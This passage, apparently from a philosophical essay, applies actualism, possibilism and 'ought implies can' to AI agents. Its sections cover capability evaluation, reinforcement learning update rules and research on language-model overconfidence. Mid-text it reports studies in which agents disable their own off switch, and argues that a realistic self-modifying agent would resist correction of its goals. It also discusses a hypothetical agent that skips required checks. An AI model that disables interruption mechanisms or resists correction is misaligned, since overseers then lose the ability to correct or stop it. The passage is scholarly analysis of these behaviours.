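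Their procedure for evaluating a model has four main parts:

1. Write many questions that call for the capability.
2. Put them to the model under several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts and methods of sampling.
3. Discard the answers on which the model wasn't trying.
4. See whether there is any set of conditions under which it reliably succeeds on the rest.

If there is, the model has the capability. They warn against firm conclusions when the model tries on only a narrow range of questions.

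On this account, the late-shortcut agent can run its check, because it succeeds when it tries, and skipping the check on some jobs doesn't count as trying and failing. This is close to what Estlund says about people, and it also distinguishes "won't" from "can't".

The account also helps with an agent that skips the check because the instruction is no longer in its working text. Earlier, this agent seemed neither unwilling nor unable to run the check. Harding and Sharadin distinguish a general capability from a deployment-specific one, for which evaluators hold fixed whatever won't vary in use. The agent has the general capability because it runs the check under some conditions, such as when given a reminder near the end. It lacks the deployment-specific capability if the company's set-up never supplies a reminder.

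An agent's specific capability is usually what matters for deciding what it ought to do. "Some set of conditions" could include a strange prompt that nobody has found. An agent that would do a perfect migration if someone gave it the right forty-word prompt is in much the same position as Portmore's Safar, who could open the safe if he could use the combination.

### Whether a program could have done otherwise

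List (2024) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that what a system can do depends on the level at which we describe it. There may be only one thing it can do next given the exact state of every circuit, but several given a description of its goals and beliefs. If we used only the first description, ought implies can would excuse every failure, because the system could never have done anything else. List thinks the second description is the relevant one if we can't explain the system's behaviour without treating it as an agent choosing between options.

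In List's view, a chess computer fails this test because we can explain its moves as the output of a fixed rule. More complex systems might pass. He also argues that being predictable doesn't remove alternatives. His friends know that he will order a non-alcoholic drink, but he could order something else. Likewise, an agent whose logs show that it skips its check on 95% of jobs may still have an alternative.

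Passing List's test would not be enough to make a system morally responsible, because he thinks responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought. Even if a system fails the test, it can still be useful to talk about what it is able to do. For example, we can say that a chess program was able to find a better move, meaning that it reliably finds such moves in similar positions, without settling whether the program is an agent. Harding and Sharadin deliberately leave that question open.

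### The Codex definition of misalignment

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, was an early attempt to separate "can't" from "doesn't" in AI safety. It gives sufficient conditions for calling a model "intent misaligned": the model outputs B where the user would prefer A, it can output A, and it can distinguish situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B.

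"Capable" here includes latent capacities that engineers could bring out with a better prompt, by altering the model's internals, or by fine-tuning, which means training it further on much less data than it first learned from. A model also counts as capable of one task if it can do a second task that requires the first.

The researchers tested Codex on 158 short programming problems. They presented each problem either alone or after three worked examples, whose solutions were either all correct or all contained subtle bugs. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling it to write correct code regardless helped only a little. The researchers inferred that Codex was capable of better code because it did better after good examples. They also assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach it to recognise the instruction. From these two points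 they concluded that it was misaligned. They admitted that the bugs might have confused Codex and left it unable to write good code, but thought this unlikely to matter much because such bugs are common in the code it learned from.

By this definition, an agent without write access is not misaligned when it fails to finish the migration. The late-shortcut agent is misaligned if it can tell that the company wants the check. The agent that needs a checklist is also misaligned, because a prompt would bring out the better behaviour. The definition works well for its purpose of finding problems that greater capability would not fix. It would be a poor general standard, because a developer could meet it by making a model worse. An agent that has lost the capacity to compare records can't be misaligned for not comparing them, so the definition allows the same excuse as in Adams's case.

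Later accounts define capability differently. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) can bring it out, and as absent if the model needs explicit training. A skill that appears after a little fine-tuning is therefore latent on the 2021 definition and apparently absent on this one. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and parameters (the numbers set during training). This implies that a fine-tuned model is a different model, whose successes don't belong to its predecessor. A charge of misalignment based on what a model could do after fine-tuning would then fail, even though the model's behaviour had not changed.

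### When the best choice is too hard to compute

Some moral demands may be beyond any computer. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) examines how much computation it would take to follow the main moral theories, and begins with the example of a salad bar. A quick way to make a salad is to take every ingredient that tastes good on its own, which takes time proportional to the number of ingredients. But ingredients that are good separately can be horrible together, so to be sure of the best salad you would have to consider every combination. There are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of n ingredients. Thirty ingredients give more than a billion salads, which would take about 34 years to consider at one per second, and each further ingredient doubles the time.

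Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as n² or n³. Finding the best salad is an NP-hard problem, and almost all computer scientists believe that such problems are intractable. Stenseke argues that most of the problems set by consequentialism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics are intractable too, especially if the agent has to solve them optimally. The sources of difficulty include the number of possible plans, the work of inferring causes, the behaviour of other agents and the demands of learning. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible and that machines will have to trade optimality against efficiency.

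These results concern the worst cases as problems grow, but a particular choice may be small or easy. Five ingredients make only 31 salads, and a coding agent deciding the order in which to move four tables can check all 24 possibilities. So even if ought implies can, it doesn't follow that machines are never obliged to do the best thing.

An agent may be unable to work out which act is best and still be able to do it. Anyone can put cucumber and onion in a bowl, even if it would take 34 years to establish that this is the best salad. If duties are objective, and "can" means only that each step is open to the agent when it gets there, the best act may still be required. If duties depend on the agent's evidence, or on what it could do by now intending to, the search may well be beyond it, and the duty lapses. Whether "intractable" implies "not required" therefore depends on which kind of "ought"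 and which kind of "can" are meant, and complexity theory doesn't settle that.

The step does succeed against a narrower demand. Suppose a designer requires a system to compute the best plan for any set of tables, however large, within a minute. If no system could do that, then on the ability reading no system has a duty to do it. Even then, the system isn't free to do as it likes. *Stoic Ethics for Artificial Agents* (Murray 2017) suggests that an agent that can't feasibly run the optimal algorithm should approximate it, or consider how it would handle a simpler version of the problem. Similarly, a person may have no duty to find the perfect salad but can still recognise that some ingredients, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple, don't go together.

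### The system's ability and its maker's

Murray also holds that factors outside an AI agent's control shouldn't lead us to call its behaviour morally wrong. Many of those factors are within someone else's control. The agent can't give itself write access, but the company can. The company also chooses the prompt, the tools, the number of tries and whether the agent works on a test copy, and the developer chooses the training. In the missing-access variant, the agent can't do the job, whereas the company may be unwilling to let it.

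The "ought to be able" reading is useful here. On this reading, if the agent ought to compare the records but has no means of doing so, it ought to have the means. Van Berkel and Lyon express this as the agent's own obligation. Passing it on to the maker is a further step, but a natural one, because the agent can often do no more than request access.

Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, offer a way to decide when a failure is the machine's own. Some machines meet our expectations because their designers have left them no way to do otherwise. If a toaster electrocutes someone, it has malfunctioned, and any blame goes to people. For other machines, behaving well depends on their own decisions. A machine belongs to this second group only if the best available theory of its behaviour predicts what it will do partly by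 identifying which actions are ethical, and nobody can guarantee that it will choose one of those actions.

Their example is a robot floor cleaner near a toddler and a flight of stairs. If the manufacturer sells it as a device that people must supervise, and it pushes the toddler down the stairs, the fault lies with the developers or the parents. If it normally avoids such accidents by considering the consequences of its actions, we can begin to ask whether the robot itself did something wrong.

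By this test, a coding agent that weighs the risks of each job and usually runs its check has arguably failed by its own standard if it skips the check once. An agent that loses the instruction whenever a job runs past a certain length has a defect, and the people to ask about it are those who built the agent or gave it long jobs. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues don't think the first kind of failure automatically clears the company, which may still be to blame for the part of the system that does the ethical reasoning.

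Developers have limits too, and may not know how to train an agent that never loses an instruction. If ought implies can, they have no duty to produce one, although legal standards sometimes demand more than a person or company can manage. But a company that can't get a better agent can still compare the records with a separate program or give the job to the engineer, so the agent's inability excuses at most the agent itself.

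## Whether a system should plan on its own failures

Any method that learns from experience must assign a value to the first step of a longer task, and that value depends on what the system will do next. The designer can assume that the system will take the best next step or the one it usually takes. Engineers have been making this choice in code for decades, and it resembles the choice between possibilism and actualism. They weren't thinking about moral philosophy, so the parallels here are inferences, and none is exact.

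In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action, receives a reward (a number) and arrives in a new state. It repeats this many times, keeping a running estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate. An agent that always did so might never discover that another action was better, so designers make it choose actions at random some of the time, which they call exploration.

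After each move the agent corrects its estimate. Q-learning, which dates from 1989, uses this rule:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

SARSA, named after the sequence "state, action, reward, state, action", uses this one:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received and s′ is the new state. The number α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ sets how much later rewards count. In Q-learning, "max" picks the highest estimate among the actions available in the new state. In SARSA, a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, even if that action is random.

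Suppose a habit that training doesn't reach makes the coding agent skip the check on 95% of the migrations it accepts. If we ignore γ, Q-learning moves the value of accepting towards 10, whatever the agent does next. SARSA moves it towards 10 when the agent runs the check and towards 0 when it doesn't, so the value hovers around 0.5. Declining is worth 6, so Q-learning favours accepting and SARSA favours declining.

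### Walking along a cliff

Sutton and Barto's textbook has a well-known example of the difference. An agent has to cross a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each move. If it steps off the cliff, it loses 100 points and goes back to the start. The shortest route runs along the cliff's edge and takes 13 moves, while a route along the top row takes 17.

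An agent that never slipped should walk along the edge. But suppose 10% of its moves are random and spread evenly over four directions. Then it has a 2.5% chance of stepping into the cliff at each square along the edge, and its chance of falling at least once over ten squares is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or roughly 22%. It would fall about 0.29 times per completed trip, losing 29 points to save four moves.

Q-learning still learns the edge route because it values each square as if the next move will be the best one, and the best move from the edge is never into the cliff. So the agent keeps falling off during training and scores worse than SARSA. SARSA's estimates include the falls. Lecture slides from Tufts University explain that squares on the edge are risky and so get lower values, and the agent learns the longer, safer way round.

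If the designers switch off the random moves after training, the Q-learning agent is better, because it walks the edge safely while the SARSA agent wastes four moves on every trip. If the agent will still sometimes move at random in use, the SARSA agent is better.

The difference disappears if the designers phase out the random moves during training. The agent then increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate, so the two update rules become the same and both methods settle on the edge route. Possibilists and actualists likewise agree about an agent that always does its best.

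The parallel fails because a random number generator picks the moves that cause the falls, and nothing the agent could decide at the edge would prevent them. Possibilists like Zimmerman take accidents of this kind into account, so they can recommend the safe route. Q-learning is more optimistic than possibilism here because its value estimates leave out even slips the agent can't prevent.

The late-shortcut agent also has no real counterpart in either algorithm, because a textbook agent never chooses an action it has learned is worse. Once it has learned that running the check is worth 10 and skipping it is worth 0, it runs the check on every move that isn't random.

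### When the chosen action isn't the one that happens

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied a more general version of the problem. An agent's policy selects one action and a different one occurs, perhaps because a human supervisor steps in or because the agent has damaged its own motors. They found that the response depends on the objective that the training method pursues:

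- Q-learning, and one version of SARSA, produce agents that behave as if every action they chose went ahead.
- Methods that search directly for whichever policy collects the most reward produce agents that adapt fully to what really happens.
- Another version of SARSA, which learns from the actions that really occur, allows for changes to later actions but not to the present one.

The last of these is the closest to actualism, because actualists also treat the present act as open to choice and later acts as given. It also has a similar weakness. Louise worried that an agent's decision could change the odds it was reasoning from. Langlois and Everitt show that in some environments no policy satisfies this version's objective.

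It isn't always good for an agent to adapt to changes to its actions. In one test environment, the agent could drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which its moves became erratic. In another, a supervisor might stop the agent unless it disabled its own off switch. The agents that adapted avoided the whisky but also disabled the switch, while those that ignored the changes drank the whisky and left the switch alone.

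The comparison with ethics fails here too. Possibilists treat an interruption by somebody else as a fact to plan around, whereas Q-learning ignores it. Ignoring interruptions can be useful to a designer, because an agent that plans around everything that might change its behaviour will also plan around the people who are supposed to be able to change it.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

An agent may also change its own later behaviour. In Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, each action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and a choice of the policy it will follow from the next step onwards. Two of the agents they define differ only in how they value the future:

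- An ignorant agent assumes that its present policy will continue, whatever changes it makes to itself.
- A realistic agent works out what will happen under the policy that its action leaves in place.

Both judge the result by their present goals. (A third type, the hedonistic agent, judges the future by whatever goals it will have by then, so it has a reason to give itself goals that any outcome would satisfy.)

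Suppose the coding agent plans to run the check, but could free some memory by deleting its instruction to do so. If it is ignorant, it values the job at 10 whether or not it deletes the instruction, because it assumes it will run the check either way. If it is realistic, it sees that deleting the instruction leads to an outcome worth 0.

Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of both results. An ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself, and so may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with the best policy makes only harmless changes to itself, at least in the course of events it actually follows. However, if its designers specified its goals badly and want to correct them, it will resist, because the correction makes the future worse by its current goals.

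Possibilists resemble ignorant agents in that they couldn't require the coding agent to write a checklist, since a checklist adds nothing if we assume that the agent will run the check anyway. But possibilists aren't fully ignorant. If deleting the instruction would leave the agent unable to run the check, it could no longer carry out a careful migration, and possibilists would count that against deleting the instruction.

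The realistic agent is a poor model of the procrastinating professor as well. The proof starts with an agent that has no failings and shows that it won't acquire any, whereas the professor already has one. The proof also assumes that the agent knows what each change to itself will do.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Decision theorists have a version of this dispute about people whose preferences change over time. In an example from *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017), someone on a coffee break would most like to watch one TV episode and then go back to work. Her second choice is to watch none, and her last is to watch two. But after the first episode, she will prefer to watch another. Her original preferences will return afterwards.

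If she is naive, she ignores the coming change, starts watching and sees two episodes. If she is sophisticated, she predicts that she would watch the second episode, concludes that her real choice is between none and two, and watches none. If she is resolute, she decides to watch one episode and stops after it. The professor who is asked for a review could respond in the same three ways: agree and never write it, decline, or agree and write it.

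*Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* reports an experiment in which very few subjects were sophisticated. Most were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute.

Sophisticated choice resembles actualism, since both take later choices as given and reason back to the present. But the sophisticated viewer predicts what she will *rationally* do. If rationality means acting on one's current preferences, she makes no mistake when she watches the second episode. Possibilists and actualists agree, however, that the professor acts wrongly by failing to write the review.

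The case for being resolute is that the sophisticated viewer seems to do badly by her own standards. She watches nothing, although at every moment she would rather watch one episode than none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), David Gauthier and Edward McClennen conclude that rational people deliberate in whichever way best serves their concerns, rather than always choosing the act that best serves those concerns. This sometimes means keeping to a plan against their current preferences.

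Gauthier's test is to ask, when the time comes to act, whether keeping the resolution will turn out better than never having made it. The viewer would have watched nothing without her resolution, and even while tempted she prefers one episode to none, so she should stop after one.

The view has a strange consequence in a case by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you ill for a day. If you always do what is best at the time, you know that you won't drink it, so you probably can't form the intention. Gauthier and McClennen think that if you did well to adopt the plan, you should drink the toxin. Many people find this completely implausible.

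*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* raises a deeper problem, which is that the viewer's preferences change. Gauthier first made his argument about two farmers who can help each other with the harvest. Each farmer's preferences stay the same throughout, so we can say that keeping his word serves him better. After the first episode, however, the viewer ranks highest a way of deliberating that lets her watch a second, so there is no fixed standard by which being resolute is best. If there were one, stopping after one episode would simply be the best thing to do, and nobody would need a special theory to justify it.

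The moral debate does have a fixed standard. A careful migration is worth 10 both when the company offers the job and when the check is due. Everyone therefore agrees that an agent that has accepted the job ought to run the check. They disagree about whether it ought to accept. Resolute choice helps settle that question only if the agent can make a resolution that will hold, which it can do in the checklist variant but not in the late-shortcut variant. This makes resolute choice more like securitism than possibilism, because possibilists think the agent ought to accept whether or not any resolution would hold.

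Bermúdez (2010) identifies a related tension in resolute choice, which seems compelling when we assess a whole series of choices, but not from the perspective of someone who has to act. The possibilist's verdict on the migration is similarly more useful to an evaluator than to an agent that is about to fail.

Another approach is to set up a safeguard in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could listen to the Sirens safely. For the migration, the safeguard would be a separate program that compares the records automatically. Neither Odysseus nor the company has to rely on willpower, but someone has to foresee the failure in time to set up the safeguard.

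### Do language models know when they will fail?

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, but most were somewhat better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at this, though the Claude models showed signs of improvement.

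The researchers then offered each model nine contracts in a row. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if it solved the task and lost $1 if it didn't. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its losses and was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth offer. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. All the models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high, which made the decisions worse than they could have been.

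Longer jobs don't look easier to predict. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 software tasks that required substantial changes across several files. One copy of a model did each task, and another copy estimated the chance that it had succeeded. After reading the finished code, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated 73% on average, when the true success rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% against a true rate of 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% against 27%. Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the code was correct, reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points.

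In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested a newer model, GLM-5.2, on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2 is one of the strongest models whose parameters are public. Before starting, it overestimated its chance of success by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. Two much smaller models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

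The small models' forecasts look better if we read them as claims about what the models *could* do. The table compares each model's average forecast with its single-attempt success rate and with how often at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. Each average forecast is the single-attempt rate plus the reported overconfidence.

| Model and task set | One attempt | Forecast | At least one of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
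| Tmax-9B, easier | 55% | 77% | 84% |
| Tmax-9B, harder | 32% | 56% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, easier | 42% | 80% | 85% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, harder | 22% | 63% | 56% |

In every row the forecast is closer to the last column than to the first. Suvarna and colleagues don't draw this comparison, and it may be a coincidence, since these are only averages. The task where Qwen3.5-9B predicted 88% and failed all 32 times fits neither reading. Still, a model's answer to whether it "can" do a job may not be a forecast of what it will do.

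### Forecasts during and after the job

There is little encouraging evidence so far that an agent that can't predict failure at the start will notice it partway through, in time to stop. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to re-estimate their chance of success after every step of a software task. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues found instead that confidence usually fell as the work proceeded. But it fell about as much on successful jobs as on failed ones, so an agent that stopped whenever its confidence dropped would also abandon jobs it would have completed successfully.

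Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five models on difficult research questions that required many searches. They scored how well the models' confidence separated successes from failures. The score can be read as the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. At the end of the task, the models' stated confidence scored 0.85 on average. Halfway through, no confidence measure the researchers tried scored above 0.60.

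They attribute this to agents often abandoning one line of search for another, so early confidence concerns a plan that the agent later drops. They recommend waiting until the end and using the final estimate to decide whether to start again. That would suit a migration on a test copy of the database, but on the live database the warning might come after the agent had ruined the records.

The good score at the end is also hard to reconcile with Kaddour and colleagues, whose reviewers scored only 0.51 to 0.58 on finished code. The tasks differed, and so did the source of the estimate, since Li and colleagues asked the agent that had done the searching rather than a fresh copy reading the result. It would be risky to assume that a coding agent's final confidence is as informative as a research agent's.

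Training can help an agent predict its own failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes rewarding a small agent for confidence estimates that matched its results. The agent got better at predicting early on which tasks it would fail, and its success rate didn't drop. It mostly didn't learn to predict which *attempts* at a given task would fail. This matters less when a company offers the agent a job, because the agent has to judge the task before attempting it.

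### What a wrong forecast costs

In the migration case, both overconfidence and underconfidence lead the agent to make the wrong choice. Suppose the true chance of success is 35% but the agent estimates 73%, as with GPT-5.2-Codex. It accepts the job because its estimate is above the 60% threshold, and gets 3.5 on average instead of the 6 it would have got by declining. If the true chance is 90% but the agent estimates 50%, it declines and gets 6, when accepting would have been worth 9 on average.

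An underconfident agent can lose at most 4 points on a job, the difference between a perfect migration and the engineer's work, while an overconfident one can lose up to 6, or up to 26 if a botched migration is worth −20. Before starting work, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at 99% on average, on tasks where it succeeded 22% of the time. An agent with that estimate and success rate would accept the high-stakes migration and score −13.4 on average.

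The harm from underconfidence is harder to see, though. People notice a botched database, but when the agent declines a job it could have done, the refusal looks like caution and nobody learns otherwise.

A wrong forecast may also do no harm. GLM-5.2 predicted that it would succeed on about 86% of the easier tasks, and it succeeded on 73%. Both figures are above 60%, so an agent with those rates would be right to accept the ordinary migration despite its overconfidence.

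A company could correct a consistent bias by using its own records. Kaddour and colleagues found that rescaling GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates after the fact almost eliminated the gap between predicted and actual success. But rescaling doesn't help the agent to tell good jobs from bad ones. If it succeeds on 35% of jobs and can't tell which, its corrected forecast is about 35% for every job, and it should decline them all:

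- Accepting every job is worth 3.5 per job.
- Declining every job is worth 6.
- Accepting only the jobs that will succeed is worth 0.35 × 10 + 0.65 × 6, or 7.4.

So most of the possible gain comes from the agent knowing that it is unreliable, and the rest comes from knowing when.

An agent with a good forecast still has to use it correctly. In *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), a model makes a prediction and then either acts on it or passes the decision to a human. If passing it on means a loss of c₁ and a wrong action means a loss of c₂, the model should act only when its chance of being right is at least 1 − c₁/c₂. In the migration case, declining loses 4 points compared with a perfect job and botching it loses 10, so the threshold is 1 − 4/10, or 0.6, as before.

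They tested eight models on decisions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. Some models were mostly overconfident, but Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini were underconfident in most conditions. The models also differed greatly in how much confidence they needed before acting. GPT-5-mini tended to act once its chance of being right was above about 53%, while GPT-5-nano held back until about 91%. At that higher threshold, an agent with an accurate forecast of 80% would decline the migration and lose 2 points.

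This seems to conflict with the finding that models act rationally on their own estimates. The results probably differ because Barkan and colleagues told the models what success and failure were worth, while DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju didn't in the basic version of their later experiment. When they told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer was four times as bad as asking a human, and let it reason for longer, its share of correct decisions rose from 65% to 87%.

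They then trained a small model to work through the expected costs explicitly. It made almost no mistakes, even on a kind of decision it hadn't seen in training, as long as each question came with a figure for how accurate its prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, the model generated its own, and its accuracy fell to about 84%. The rule for when to decline seems fairly easy to teach, but the agent also needs a reliable success rate to apply it. For now, a company with good logs can probably supply that rate better than the agent can.

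## Whether aiming at an unreachable ideal improves a limited system

A developer without reliable success rates for a system might skip the forecasting and train it to behave as a flawless one would. The system won't fully succeed, but it seems natural to expect that aiming at the ideal will bring it as close as it can get. Teachers assume the same when they tell pupils to copy the masters.

Economists have known since the 1950s that a system does not always improve as it gets closer to an ideal. The view that aiming at an unreachable ideal improves a limited system rests on the unstated assumption that it does.

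### The theorem of the second best

A perfectly efficient economy would meet a list of conditions, such as every price matching the cost of making one more unit. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if an economy can't meet one of these conditions, meeting the others may make things worse, so a government won't always improve the economy by bringing about more of them.

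Suppose a factory has a monopoly and also pollutes a river. Monopolists produce too little, because scarcity keeps their prices high. Factories that don't pay for their pollution produce too much. If nobody can make this factory pay, breaking up the monopoly removes one departure from the ideal, but output rises and the river gets dirtier, because the monopoly was partly offsetting the overproduction.

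In the mathematical version, we want the largest value of F(x₁, …, xₙ), where each x is an amount of some good, subject to a limit on what the economy can produce, Φ(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0. At the best point, every good i satisfies

Fᵢ/Fₙ = Φᵢ/Φₙ

Here Fᵢ is how much a little more of good i adds to F, and Φᵢ is how much productive capacity it uses. Suppose a constraint prevents the condition for good 1 from being met, so that F₁/Fₙ = kΦ₁/Φₙ, with k different from 1. The best point still available then generally violates the conditions for the other goods too.

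The same thing can happen to an AI system that copies an expert. Suppose patients can ask a human expert or an AI assistant medical questions. If the answer sounds confident, the patient acts on it at once, which is worth 10 if the answer is right and −20 if it is wrong (all numbers here are invented). If the answer sounds hesitant, the patient sees a doctor first, which is worth 7 either way because the doctor catches mistakes but takes time.

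The expert is right 95% of the time, so her confident answers average 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20, or 8.5 points, compared with 7 for hedging. The assistant is right 70% of the time. Copying her confident manner makes it more like her in one respect, but its answers then average 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1 point per patient, which is 6 points lower than if it hedged. Answering confidently is better than hedging only when accuracy is above 90%.

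A better assistant could tell which of its answers to trust. Suppose it answers 98% of the easier half of the questions correctly and 42% of the harder half, still 70% overall. If it sounds confident only on the easier half, it scores 9.4 on that half and 7 on the harder half.

| Who answers | Accuracy | Manner | Value per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 95% | Always confident | 8.5 |
| Assistant copying the expert | 70% | Always confident | 1 |
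| Cautious assistant | 70% | Always hedged | 7 |
| Assistant that knows its weak spots | 70% | Confident on the easier half | 8.2 |

The assistant in the last row sounds less like the expert than the assistant that copies her does, but its results come within 0.3 of hers.

Moving towards an ideal can do harm when the parts of the ideal depend on each other, as confidence depends on accuracy. This does not imply that it usually does harm. Opening the right patient's file, for example, helps at any level of accuracy, so a developer can safely have the system copy the expert in that respect.

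### Rewards that differ from the designer's goal

If copying the ideal can backfire, a designer might choose a target by its effects instead. Researchers in reinforcement learning have made this into a precise problem. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, separate two jobs that a reward normally does at once. One is to express what the designer wants, and the other is to guide the agent. The optimal reward problem is to find the guiding reward that leads to the best results by the designer's own measure:

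R* = argmax E[U(h) | the agent is guided by R]

U is the designer's measure, h is the history of what the agent does and what follows, and E is the expected value. "Argmax" picks the reward R for which that value is highest.

If the agent always found the behaviour that maximised its reward R, the designer could do no better than to set R equal to U. But real agents have limited time and computing power, and Sorg and colleagues claim that a well-designed reward can partly make up for these limits.

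An invented example shows how. Suppose the coding agent plans only three steps ahead. The company scores a migration 10 if the agent checks the migrated records and 0 if it doesn't, and subtracts 1 point for the time the check takes. The benefit appears ten steps after the check, when the new database turns out to work. If the company uses this score as the reward, the agent's planning includes the lost point but not the benefit, so it skips the check and gets 0.

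Now suppose the company adds a bonus of 2 for running the check. The agent sees a net gain of 1 and runs it. The company's measure ignores the bonus, so the result is 10 − 1, or 9. The company doesn't value checks for their own sake, but it gets a better result by rewarding the agent as if it did.

The best reward depends on the agent's limits, so a designer who improves an agent has to reconsider its reward. An agent that could plan ten steps ahead would run the check without a bonus. If the company gave the bonus for every check, either agent might keep checking for as long as it was allowed to. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a way to adjust the reward from experience during the agent's lifetime.

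In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues apply the same framework to evolution. They count a reward function as good if it leads to evolutionary success across a range of environments. This fits the fact that animals enjoy play and sweet food without having any idea of reproductive success.

The framework distinguishes exactly between the standard, U, and the target, R. It also gives the company the same kind of reason that Feldman gave advisers for sometimes giving false advice. But U is still needed to tell which R is best.

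### The best program for the machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian changed the standard as well as the target. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), they asked which program a given machine should run, instead of which action is best in a given situation. An agent is bounded optimal if its program does at least as well, in its environment, as any other program that the machine could run:

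l* = argmax V(l, M, E)

Here l ranges over the programs that machine M can run, and V is the expected value of running l in environment E.

One of their examples is a machine that sorts mail. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a letter arrives every second and scores 1 if it goes in the right bin, −1 if it goes in the wrong bin, and 0 if it is left for a human. A careful program reads addresses with 99% accuracy but needs two seconds per letter, so it leaves half of them for humans and averages 0.49. A quick program is 95% accurate and needs one second per letter, so it averages 0.90 and is better on this machine. On a machine twice as fast, the careful program would keep up and average 0.98.

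The quick program puts one letter in twenty in the wrong bin. Someone who judged each action separately would count all of these errors as failures. Under bounded optimality they are acceptable, because any program that avoided them on this machine would do worse overall.

Bounded optimality resembles actualism because a program's value depends on everything the program would really do, including its mistakes. It also resembles possibilism, because the comparison covers all the programs that the machine could run, even those that nobody is going to write. Russell and Subramanian did not discuss either view.

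Bounded optimality, which judges a system against the best program its machine could run, is a very demanding standard. Finding that program may be much harder than the task itself, and nobody knows the best program for a modern data centre. Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser version, which a program meets if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would match the best program for the original machine in all sufficiently complex environments. Even so, people who want a modest standard for a limited system may find it harder to work out the best the machine could do than what a flawless agent would do. For example, a flawless mail sorter would put every letter in the right bin.

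### What the ideal is still good for

The medical assistant example shows how an ideal can be useful even if nobody expects a system to reach it. An ideal assistant, always right and always confident, would score 10. The cautious assistant scores 7, so it can gain at most 3 points, and we can rank proposed improvements by how much of that gap they close.

Comparing the assistant with the ideal also helps show which limits are worth removing. If the developer raised the cautious assistant's accuracy from 70% to 85% on every question, patients would gain nothing, because a confident manner would still be worth only 5.5 and the assistant should keep hedging. Teaching it to recognise its reliable answers would gain 1.2 points, or 40% of the gap, with no change in accuracy. A developer who had accepted the cautious assistant as good enough would have no reason to look for either improvement.

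Finally, the ideal that every patient promptly gets the right treatment remains the right standard when the system improves. By contrast, "always hedge" is the right rule at 70% accuracy if the assistant can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, but at 95% it wastes 1.5 points per patient.

Political philosophers have argued for decades over whether ideals help us improve imperfect societies. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls held that we should work out what a perfectly just society would be like before turning to the injustices around us, an approach called ideal theory. Amartya Sen replied that we can compare two societies without knowing what a perfect one would be like, just as we can compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Denali without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain. The approach that starts from actual injustices and asks how to reduce them is called non-ideal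 theory.

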